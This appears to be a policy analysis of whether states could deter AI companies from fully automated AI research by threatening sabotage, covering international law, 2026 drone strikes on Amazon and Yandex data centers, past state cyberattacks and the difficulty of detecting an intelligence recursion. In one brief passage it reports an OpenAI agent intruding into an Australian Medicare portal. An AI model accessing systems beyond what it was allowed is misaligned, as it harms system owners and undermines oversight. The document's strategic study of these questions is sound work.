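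A company's contracts can also make it harder to withdraw from a threatened project. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises technology companies on the legal risks of operating near a war. Many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from obligations that an extraordinary event prevents it from meeting. Depending on the wording, a company may have to show that the event was unforeseeable, which is difficult if a hostile government announced it in advance. Some US government contracts also require a supplier to keep essential services running through a crisis. Withdrawing could therefore be expensive, or the company's own government could forbid it.

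The company's leaders may not be thinking mainly about money. Miotti notes that Sam Altman has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, while describing OpenAI as above all a superintelligence research company. The prospect of losing a data center may not deter someone who accepts that danger to build the technology. He may also believe that if his company stops, a less careful one will build it first. But founders who really fear what they are building might welcome an excuse to slow down, particularly if the same threat restrained their competitors.

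A host can also shield a company from the threat by defending its data centers or promising to pay for damage. Hickey and colleagues mention investment treaties as another possible source of compensation for sites abroad. Many of these treaties oblige a state to take reasonable care to protect foreign investors' property, so an American company might bring a claim against a Gulf state that had failed to do so. Exceptions for national security could defeat the claim, but the more compensation a company expects, the weaker the threat against it.

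The most serious difficulty, though, is that the company would keep much of the gain from success and bear only part of the harm from an attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that success would earn a company $500 billion, sabotage would cost it $100 billion, and there is a 60% chance that sabotage happens and defeats the project. The expected gain is 40% of $500 billion, or $200 billion, and the expected loss is 60% of $100 billion, or $60 billion. The company comes out $140 billion ahead on average, so it has reason to carry on.

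Now suppose that the sabotage would start a wider conflict that cost the rest of the country $1 trillion. Even if the host counted all the company's profit as its own, its expected loss would be 60% of $1.1 trillion, or $660 billion, against the same expected gain of $200 billion. The threat would easily deter the host but not the company. Limited liability makes this worse, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much damage other people suffer.

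This is a reason to address the threat to the host, unless the host itself expects the gains from superintelligence to outweigh the harm of a war. It may also be a reason to use both routes. A foreign government could warn the host in private while its known readiness to attack made investors wary of the company.

Even a company that wanted to comply might need its host government's help. It would have to convince the foreign state that it had stopped, perhaps by letting inspectors examine its models and records. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic could not have let a foreigner use Fable 5, even remotely, without a license. A company under a similar restriction can't show its compliance to a rival government unless its own government agrees, and a government that has refused to yield is unlikely to agree.

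Assurance is also harder when the foreign state objects to something the company does not control. To obtain American chips, the Emirati AI company G42 had to phase out hardware from the Chinese company Huawei. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) describes such conditions as a loyalty test, and attributes G42's later appearance on an Iranian target list to its choice of the American side. If that is right, G42 probably could not have protected itself by changing how it trained its models. A threat meant to stop an intelligence recursion would have to be clearly about the recursion, not the company's nationality or its government's wars.

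### A company that defies its host

All of this assumes that the company obeys its own government. If it didn't, that government would be far better placed to stop it than any foreign state, because it could cut off a data center's electricity or send the police. A company that openly defied its government would probably not last long.

In the harder cases, the police would not be enough. The company might hide an intelligence recursion until it was well advanced, or spread copies of its model across data centers in several countries. Or the government might depend on the company too much to act against it. There was a hint of this dependence in early 2026. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and at the same time said he intended to keep its model Claude in military systems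 for up to six months.

A company that openly defied its host government would lose much of its political protection. The host would have little reason to risk a war for the company, and would share some of the foreign state's fears, since a company with superintelligence could overpower its own government first. The host might then welcome foreign help, but it would also have an incentive to seize the project instead of destroying it. That could be the worst outcome for the foreign state, because a hostile government would then control the system instead of an unruly company.

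The two governments would therefore have to agree on what happened to the model and the chips afterward. If an American company ignored an order from Washington to stop, the United States might accept intelligence about where the company kept copies of its model, or ask other countries to shut down the computers the company rented there. It would be very unlikely to invite Chinese hackers into American data centers. If each government acted on its own territory, none would have to trust a rival to carry out an attack. An ally such as Britain might take part more directly.

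If the foreign state attacked without first warning the host government, the public could come to see the company as a victim and expect the government to defend it, even if the government had been about to close it. A warning would avoid this, but someone might tip off the company.

### The law on sabotaging a foreign company

A company that defies its host state keeps the legal protection of being on that state's territory. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state, and it makes no exception for privately owned buildings. If China bombed an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi, it would be using force against the United Arab Emirates, regardless of how the United States viewed the attack.

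Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also forbids threats of force. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because a government that publicly promised to strike data centers would already be violating the Charter unless the strike itself would be lawful. A government that respected the rule, or wanted to appear to, would tend to prefer covert methods, which communicate a red line poorly.

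The main exception is self-defense, which Article 51 of the Charter permits if an armed attack occurs. Many governments also accept preemption of an imminent attack, but far fewer accept preventive attacks, and sabotage of an AI project would nearly always be preventive. Some states, including the United States, claim a right to act in self-defense against an armed group on foreign soil if the territorial state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Terranova (2023), a law journal note, considers how this disputed doctrine should apply to non-state actors that use AI, and suggests removing the word "unable" from the test. The doctrine might cover a company whose system was attacking other countries, but it would not cover one that was only building a dangerous system, even if the host state had lost all control of the company.

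The host can remove the legal obstacle by consenting to the sabotage. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, valid consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful. A host that asked for help against a defiant company could therefore authorize a foreign cyberattack within agreed limits.

Cyber sabotage without consent is easier to justify legally than a missile strike, though still not easy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study by independent experts, treats a cyber operation as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, a center for military law at West Point, concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations would fall below this threshold. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged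 Iranian uranium centrifuges, crossed it, but no government has said so. Corrupting a company's training data would probably not count as a use of force, but setting its equipment on fire might.

Other rules apply below the threshold. States may not coerce one another in matters that each is entitled to decide for itself, and AI policy is presumably one of these. Quiet sabotage without a demand might not count as coercion, but a demand that the host restrain its companies makes it look much more like coercion. The demand that makes an attack useful for deterrence may therefore also make it unlawful.

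Governments also dispute whether a cyber intrusion without force or coercion violates sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains the disagreement as a trade-off. Treating such intrusions as violations gives a state more protection against them but less freedom for its own operations abroad. A country that wanted both to threaten foreign AI projects and to protect its own would have trouble choosing a position.

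A state that has suffered a wrong may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that the earlier wrong excuses. Under the Commission's articles, it may take them only against a state that has itself broken an obligation, so when a company runs the project, it matters whether the company's conduct counts as the host state's. It generally does if the company exercises governmental authority, if the state directs or controls the conduct, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Funding or regulating a company is not normally enough. A foreign government could instead argue that the host had failed in its own duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm others, but this would be difficult before any harm had happened.

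Countermeasures must not involve force. They must be proportionate and aim to bring the other state back into compliance with its obligations, and their effects should be reversible as far as possible. Interrupting a data center's network connection might be reversible, but destroying the only copy of a model would not be.

The plea of necessity fits a private project better, because it does not require the host state to have done anything wrong. Article 25 of the Commission's articles allows a state to break an obligation when this is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the state making the plea must not have contributed to the situation. A government might well argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence was such a peril. It would have to explain why negotiation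 could not have worked, and why the danger was imminent when experts disagreed about whether it existed. If that government had also been racing to build superintelligence, the host could argue that its accuser had helped create the danger. On the usual view, the plea would not excuse a missile strike, because necessity cannot justify aggression.

The rules on choosing targets in war are separate from the rules on starting one, so a state can choose its targets lawfully and still have started the war unlawfully. The targeting rules bind attackers and defenders equally, and they apply even if a state calls its strike limited. Just Security points out that when Iran hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, its bombardment itself began an armed conflict with those countries.

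In an armed conflict, a data center is either a military objective or a civilian object. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that the law has no separate category for sites that serve both soldiers and civilians. To be a military objective, the data center must make an effective contribution to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. A center that processes intelligence for an army would qualify, but having trained a military model before the war would not be enough if the army no longer uses or plans to use that model.

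Planned military use can be enough to make a site a military target, but it has to be close to certain. A rival's fear that a commercial project may one day produce a decisive weapon would probably not be enough, because an attacker who is in doubt has to presume that the site is civilian. The company strengthens the attacker's case if it rents the same computers to its own country's armed forces. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to separate military from civilian work, but admit that this may not yet be feasible for many of them.

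A company's engineers are civilians, so an attacker is not allowed to target them unless they directly participate in the hostilities. Refining a model that picks out military targets might arguably count as direct participation, but training a general-purpose model almost certainly doesn't.

An attacker may not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, even when striking a military objective. Lawyers disagree about which harm counts. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel regard an indivisible data center as a military objective in its entirety, so they would not count damage to the civilian servers inside, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would. Under both views, foreseeable injuries outside the building would count, such as those of patients whose hospital had lost a critical service. Building data centers in remote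 places, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would not protect those patients.

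## What happened when states attacked or confronted companies?

No state is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to slow it down. But states have attacked technology companies for other reasons, and in 2026 they began hitting data centers with drones and missiles. These attacks and some older cyberattacks are the best available evidence of how willing states are to strike a company and how the company responds.

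### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel launched a surprise offensive against Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, a data center in the United Arab Emirates caught fire. It belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computers to banks, governments and other customers. In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, AWS said only that "objects" had struck the building. According to The Stack, Amazon took nearly 36 hours to say that the objects were drones. It then reported that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates, and that another had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. Fortune (2026) quoted Amazon as saying that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage.

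The best-supported count of damaged Amazon sites is four, two in the Emirates and two in Bahrain, but published counts vary. Amazon's March notice lists three, and EnterpriseAM, a business news service, adds a second site in Bahrain, damaged in April. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted at least five damaged sites by early August, but that figure covers attacks by both sides, including an American attack on an Iranian data center. Amazon's four sites and the Iranian one would add up to five. CNN also dates the first attack in Bahrain to April 30, which cannot be right if Amazon's March notice is accurate. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, mentions one damaged facility each in the Emirates and Bahrain, perhaps because Amazon reports outages by region.

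On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the claim. CNN later reported it as a second attack on a data center Iran had already hit, so it probably doesn't add to the number of sites hit.

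Iran gave two reasons for the July strike. Iranian media called it retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). The Iranian statement that CNN cites blamed Amazon for providing cloud services to American military intelligence. Both reasons may have been true, but Amazon could in principle act only on the second, by giving up a military contract. It had no way to stop the United States from bombing a construction site.

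The outages lasted far longer than the first notices suggested. In March, Amazon listed 25 services as interrupted and 34 others as affected, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. In mid-September, the Journal found more than 130 services still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each.

Amazon divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centers designed to keep working if a neighboring zone fails. This precaution failed in Bahrain. In *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, Markovic (2026) explains that the damage in April disrupted a second zone there and took the whole region offline. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. In *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon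 Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Amazon's admission that the damage exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Customers in Bahrain would have to wait until early 2027 for the next update.

Amazon said that most of its customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible. A bank can run its app from Frankfurt if it has a copy of its records, so losing a building hurt Amazon much more than it hurt most of its customers.

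Iran was willing to strike a company, but it attacked ordinary cloud facilities during a war and was not trying to stop anyone's AI research. A government whose country is already being bombed has much less to lose by hitting an American company than a government at peace. Iran also hit Amazon in two small neighboring countries, not in the United States. The case therefore provides little direct evidence about whether a country such as China would attack a training run in Texas.

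### What the companies and governments did next

The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that they gave Amazon's support for the American military as the reason. Their list of 18 companies, including G42, came about a month after the first strikes. CNN and Responsible Statecraft mention a list of 29 targets. Both numbers could be correct, since CNN's description suggests a list of sites, and one company can own several.

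Amazon does not seem to have stopped working for the American military, if that was the aim. In August, CNN still described it as one of the companies sharing a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Amazon responded by telling customers to move their data, giving them relief on their bills, and saying that it remained committed to both countries.

Other investors mostly carried on as well. EnterpriseAM reported in October that construction had generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, of which $2 billion was new. The first 200 megawatts of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building with American partners, were still due by the end of the year.

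There were also signs of caution. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi complex and planned eventually to take a fifth of its capacity, but by mid-September it had not signed a lease, according to the Journal's sources. OpenAI did not comment, so its reasons are unknown. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centers in the region, told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had become more hesitant about new investments. Insurance became much more expensive, and some insurers no longer wanted the business. The Journal estimates that an AI data center costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so the complete five-gigawatt complex would put at least $250 billion of buildings and equipment within 200 miles of Iran.

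The attacks seem to have affected new commitments more than projects already under way. A company loses a lot by abandoning a half-built data center but little by waiting to sign a new deal. Gok warns against treating the war as the main factor, and mentions other possible explanations, including equipment shortages and doubts about whether the region will attract enough customers.

The host governments tried to make their data centers harder to hit. The Emirates considered spreading the planned complex across the country instead of building it on a single 26-square-kilometer site, although the first gigawatt would stay where it was. Officials also discussed building underground and placing drone defenses nearby. G42 and the Saudi company Humain announced plans to harden their infrastructure. Meanwhile, the Emirates let some organizations move data abroad despite their usually strict rules.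 On the second day of the strikes, Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) had described the idea of contracts that would let critical AI systems shift to allied countries within minutes.

This result is awkward for MAIM, because its proponents want states to leave their AI projects exposed, and governments that had seen data centers burn did the opposite. Cost may limit how much protection they add. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that there are many ways to harden a data center but that they are expensive, which makes the Gulf a less attractive place to build.

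The United States did not ask the American companies to withdraw. According to CNN, it responded by attacking an Iranian data center. In July, it let G42 and American companies operating in the Emirates obtain advanced chips without export licenses. If Iran hoped to separate Washington from its partners' AI industry, the early result was closer cooperation.

### The "Persian Gulf Data Authority"

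In a post on October 18, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator and the speaker of its parliament, said a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" was coming. He warned the region's governments, funds and firms, which supply AI companies with money, land and power, to give nothing to any AI or data company that helped with invasions or the killing of children. He added, "Assist them and face our enforcement," according to the English text in AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms linked to attacks*. Europa Press' *Irán advierte a los países de la región contra "dar recursos* (2026) noted that he did not explain what the authority would be or do.

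The threat resembles the secondary sanctions that the United States uses against foreign banks that deal with Iran. An AI company may be willing to risk an attack, but it still needs a landlord and an electricity supplier, which have less to gain from its success. In principle, threatening them can put pressure on a company that doesn't respond to threats itself. But the red line is unclear. A Gulf investment fund cannot easily tell whether a company with one Pentagon contract among thousands of customers counts as aiding an invasion, or whether selling its shares would make the fund safe.

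Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made a different threat less than a week before Ghalibaf's post. He warned that Iran might attack data centers, AI infrastructure and undersea cables in the region if the United States and Israel resumed their offensive. This threat was addressed to Washington and used the data centers as leverage. He repeated it to CNN in early December, saying that such strikes would plunge the American economy into a new Great Depression.

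Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that about half a dozen analysts whom CNN consulted doubted this. They thought large, sustained attacks could seriously harm the Gulf economies, but that global networks would keep running and the American economy would escape harm. According to EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán*, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies expected the Gulf states to suffer most, because they would lose their reputation as a safe place to invest. If so, carrying out Rezaei's threat would hurt the host countries much more than the government he wanted to deter.

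### The strikes on Yandex

Drone strikes in Russia came closer to hitting an AI project. On October 8, 2026, a Ukrainian drone attack started a fire at a data center in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and stopped all work there. The site housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) reports further strikes on a large Yandex facility in the Kaluga region the next day and, on October 11, on the data center in Vladimir that housed the third supercomputer.

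It is unclear whether the drones targeted the supercomputers, as TechRadar writes. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) notes that the data center in Sasovo shares its site with a machine-tool plant that serves the defense industry, and that either could have been the target. Since September 23, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine, on the grounds that they handled military intelligence. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes on Yandex, but in remarks quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, he said that Ukraine was responding in kind to attacks on its own data centers. He was describing a reprisal, not an attempt to stop a dangerous AI system. Yandex was also hardly a runaway project, since its rival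 Sberbank estimated that Russian developers were six to nine months behind the leaders.

Sources disagree about how much the strikes damaged Yandex's AI work. In mid-October, specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three supercomputers, and that replacing their chips could take years because of shortages. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying on October 26 that all three machines were unharmed, had been moved to safer locations and would continue training models. Yandex had an interest in playing down the damage, while the specialists were estimating it from outside. Even on the company's account, the machines were not yet running again more than two weeks after the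 strikes.

The customers' losses are better documented. Yandex could not recover 2.84% of the data in its cloud because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups there, the company says in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex then made backups automatic for new virtual machines and opened another zone at a separate location. Some Russian businesses looked for computers in Kazakhstan.

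Yandex did not give up training AI, and nobody had demanded it. The Russian government's behavior may matter more for MAIM. In August, before the strikes, President Putin gave the state the power to take over important infrastructure if its owners protected it poorly against drones. A host government that responds to attacks this way could turn a private AI project into a state one, which a foreign rival would probably like even less.

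### Three earlier cyberattacks

States have also attacked companies by hacking them, usually under an invented name. In August 2012, a program called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, and left an image of a burning American flag. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility and accused the Saudi government of crimes in Syria, Bahrain and elsewhere. American officials blamed Iran, whose own nuclear and oil industries had recently suffered cyberattacks, but Iran denied involvement.

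The attack badly disrupted Aramco's office work, but oil kept flowing because production ran on separate systems. The company rebuilt its network and continued as before. Saudi investigators blamed an organized group working from several continents, without publicly naming Iran, and Saudi Arabia announced no retaliation. Aramco does not decide Saudi foreign policy, so it could hardly have satisfied the attackers.

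In February 2014, hackers attacked Las Vegas Sands, a casino company controlled by Sheldon Adelson, to punish him for suggesting a few months earlier that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. They wiped many of the company's computers and put a message on its websites condemning the encouragement of weapons of mass destruction. The damage reportedly came to $40 million or more, though the casinos stayed open. Adelson remained one of the most generous donors to American politicians who wanted a hard line on Iran. The American director of national intelligence publicly blamed Iran a year after the attack, but the United States announced no specific response.

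The attack on Sony Pictures, an American film studio with a Japanese parent company, was the only one of the three cases in which the attackers got what they wanted, though only for a few days. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. North Korea had called the film an act of war in June 2014, and Sony had softened the scene of Kim's death. In November, hackers erased data on thousands of the studio's computers and began publishing its emails, employees' personal information and unreleased films. They first asked for money, then in December demanded that Sony withdraw the film and threatened cinemas with violence, alluding to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

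The large American cinema chains refused to show the film, and on December 17 Sony canceled its release. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement, and President Obama said Sony had made a mistake. Within a week of the cancellation, Sony released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas. The United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea in January 2015. Sony estimated that the attack cost it about $35 million that financial year.

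The attackers of Sony made a specific demand that the studio could meet by itself. The attackers of Aramco and Sands made no similar demand, which may help explain why neither company changed course. The Sony case also shows how cinemas with little at stake in the film could force the studio to make a decision, much as Ghalibaf hoped to put pressure on AI companies through their investors. But once the demand was public, the host government had a reason to encourage the studio to resist. A demand that an American AI company stop its research would probably provoke the same reaction, and the company would have far more to lose by complying than Sony did.

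Three cases is a small sample, and it may be unrepresentative. When a company quietly gives in to a private threat, there is no attack to investigate, so the public record probably makes companies look more defiant than they are.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australia responded with a parliamentary inquiry.

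Australia treated the intrusion as a matter of corporate accountability, which fits the legal rule that a company's acts are not normally attributed to its host state. If a foreign intelligence service had broken into the same portal, a government might have expelled diplomats or imposed sanctions. An inquiry can take evidence, embarrass a company and recommend new laws, but it cannot directly change how OpenAI trains its models in the United States. The prospect of stricter rules in a wealthy market still gives the company some reason to cooperate.

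Australia is a close ally of the United States, and one intrusion into a health portal is far less serious than a system that threatens the state. A rival that already suspected the company of working for the American government might react much more harshly to the same event.

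## Could outsiders tell that a project had crossed the line?

A government that wanted to stop an intelligence recursion would have to find out what the computers in a data center were doing and how much the staff still supervised them. Iran did not need this information before attacking Amazon's data centers, because it objected to the company's work for the American military, which was public knowledge.

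Three of the seven conditions for deterrence in Abecassis's essay for MIRI concern this problem. The target must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and the deterring side must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Nuclear deterrence meets all three fairly well. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and that a state can see the missiles coming in time to react. They doubt that AI development has any comparable event.

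### Research becomes automated by degrees

A recursion is fully autonomous research, so a company that keeps a few people involved has not technically begun one, but it may still gain most of the speed. Suppose AI systems do 90% of a company's research work 100 times as fast as people, while people do the other 10% at their usual pace. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 10 days of human work and just under one day of AI work. That is about nine times as fast, close to the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed for a full recursion.

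The example ignores the time researchers spend waiting for chips, and the tasks left to people might be the slowest. But a company could plausibly gain a large lead without crossing the line. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made a similar criticism of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

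Monitoring whether a project has crossed the line is even harder. Abecassis expects the speedup to grow smoothly as each new model gives researchers a little more help. This invites salami tactics, in which a project advances in steps too small to provoke a response. Outsiders who see thousands of AI agents writing and testing software also might not be able to tell whether the agents are building a shopping app or designing the next model. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, even if its developers only wanted to sell programming tools.

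Testing the model would not settle the question, because its developers would keep improving it. If an inspector correctly found in March that the model could not run research on its own, that finding might be out of date by June.

Abecassis also worries that little separates permitted work from a decisive advantage. It is acceptable for a company to let AI write software by itself, but the same AI might soon design a decisive weapon. A line drawn at the start of a recursion comes about as late as possible, so a rival would have to notice and respond almost at once. He would rather draw the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But an earlier line forbids more work that is harmless, and it strengthens the objection by Rehman and colleagues that a state which obeys the threat loses its AI program anyway.

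The remaining condition, clear communication, may be harder to meet than it looks. A rule such as "no fully autonomous research" is easy to state, but the two sides could disagree in good faith about what it means. For example, if an employee approved every new model after reading only a summary written by another AI system, the company would call this human supervision, but a rival might not.

### Arnold's observability argument

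The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that rivals could not see enough to tell whether a project had crossed the line, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He fears both false positives and false negatives. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and sabotage its projects, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. American spies might also miss a powerful new Chinese model design, allowing China to reach superintelligence first.

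Governments may misjudge a project's progress by measuring the wrong things. They can track chips, data centers and computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, none of which satellites can photograph. Arnold gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

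But DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders, not pulling away from them. A recursion with 10,000 AI researchers would need many chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. A rival can therefore judge from chips which companies are able to attempt a recursion, but chips are a poor guide to which company is attempting one, because the same chips could be serving customers.

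OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its Astra model after early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. An outsider who could measure only the total would have missed a major change in the company's research.

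Arnold also doubts that spies or inspectors could keep up with a "fast takeoff," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which an intelligence explosion takes minutes, hours or days. Even the possibility of a fast takeoff is destabilizing, because a government that suspects its rival is close has to choose between waiting for better information and attacking immediately. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has a motive to attack first.

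Outsiders would also have to watch many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some spread over several sites, and several more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier task, because security at Western companies is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Chinese companies often release their models openly, which partly makes up for the United States' disadvantage. This imbalance is awkward for a threat that is supposed to be mutual, since American leaders might have to act on much weaker evidence than Chinese leaders.

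Spying can itself cause a crisis, because the victim cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to check on a project or steal it. Arnold expects governments to respond with secrecy and perhaps with disinformation that understates their progress. A company that feared sabotage would have the same reason to understate its own.

### How often an alarm would be true

A calculation with invented figures shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose intelligence agencies suspect 1,000 projects, and 5% of them are in recursion. The agencies catch 80% of the real recursions and raise a false alarm over 10% of the projects that are not in recursion. There are far fewer than 1,000 frontier projects, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.

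| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In recursion | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are true, or about 30%. Innocent projects outnumber guilty ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Catching every recursion would raise the true share only to 34%, or 50 of 145 alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 81%.

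The agencies could also wait for a second, independent alarm. If it had the same error rates as the first, 77% of the projects that set off both alarms would be in recursion, but the agencies would miss 36% of the projects in recursion instead of 20%. Two reports based on the same hacked messages would not be independent.

A government might attack even if there were only a 30% chance that the project had crossed the line. Attacking on every alarm minimizes its expected loss if sabotage works and the government thinks allowing a recursion is more than about 2.4 times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project. A government that feared for its survival would probably put the ratio far higher. If it attacked on every alarm, seven out of ten attacks would hit companies that had respected the line.

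This would weaken the assurance that a deterrent threat needs, because a company's executives would know that their data centers might be attacked even if they complied. On these figures, an innocent company faces a 10% chance of attack each time the agencies assess it, and a 34% chance of at least one attack over four independent assessments. It still does better by complying, because a recursion would raise the chance to 80% per assessment.

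### Can a threat win inspections?

Inspections could reduce false alarms, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. A state whose projects might otherwise be attacked has a reason to let its rival inspect them. Abecassis objects that this is circular. The rival threatens to sabotage any project that crosses the line, but it cannot tell whether a project has crossed the line without the inspections that the threat was supposed to secure.

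He thinks a state could get around this problem by threatening other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival agrees to inspections. He considers this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. He would also want the closest possible scrutiny of any openness it produced.

A state could instead set its red line at any refusal to admit inspectors. A refusal is easy to observe, so the circularity would disappear. But demanding inspections would amount to compellence, and it would treat every company that protects its trade secrets as a suspect. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials took Iraq's failure to account for its old chemical and biological weapons as evidence that it still had them, but it had no stockpiles.

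The problem is also less severe than Abecassis suggests, because spying gives states some information before any inspection. A state with weak evidence could make a mild threat, win limited access and use what it learned to decide whether to demand more. Hendrycks and Khoja describe something similar in their AI Frontiers reply, where they expect deterrence to begin with each state's own capabilities and develop into international verification. This approach takes time, and it requires a target that would rather grant some access than hide.

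### Time, ambiguity and talks

Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be enough time because, they say, most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. If they are right, Bostrom's fast takeoff is not the main worry, but a few months could still be too short. Suppose a recursion makes research ten times as fast, and a rival needs two months to detect it and one more to decide how to respond. By then the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. Even if it doesn't have superintelligence yet, it could be much better able to defend itself.

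Forecasts of the interval may also be unreliable. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that it may be difficult either to detect or to rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line, states could use inspections to enforce earlier lines. Their proposal is sensible, but it assumes that the inspections already exist.

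They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite containing vague words such as "reasonable".

Neither comparison fits automated research well. A national blackout is obvious, so a rival can be unsure only about how bad it would have to be. With a recursion, the two sides might not even agree that anything had happened. Courts decide what is reasonable after hearing evidence from both sides, with earlier rulings to guide them. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would mean too little to influence a rival.

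Ambiguity has the advantage of making salami tactics riskier. A company could go right up to a clear line, such as full autonomy, but may stop well short if it is unsure where the line is. However, a company that wants to comply also has trouble working out what would keep it safe.

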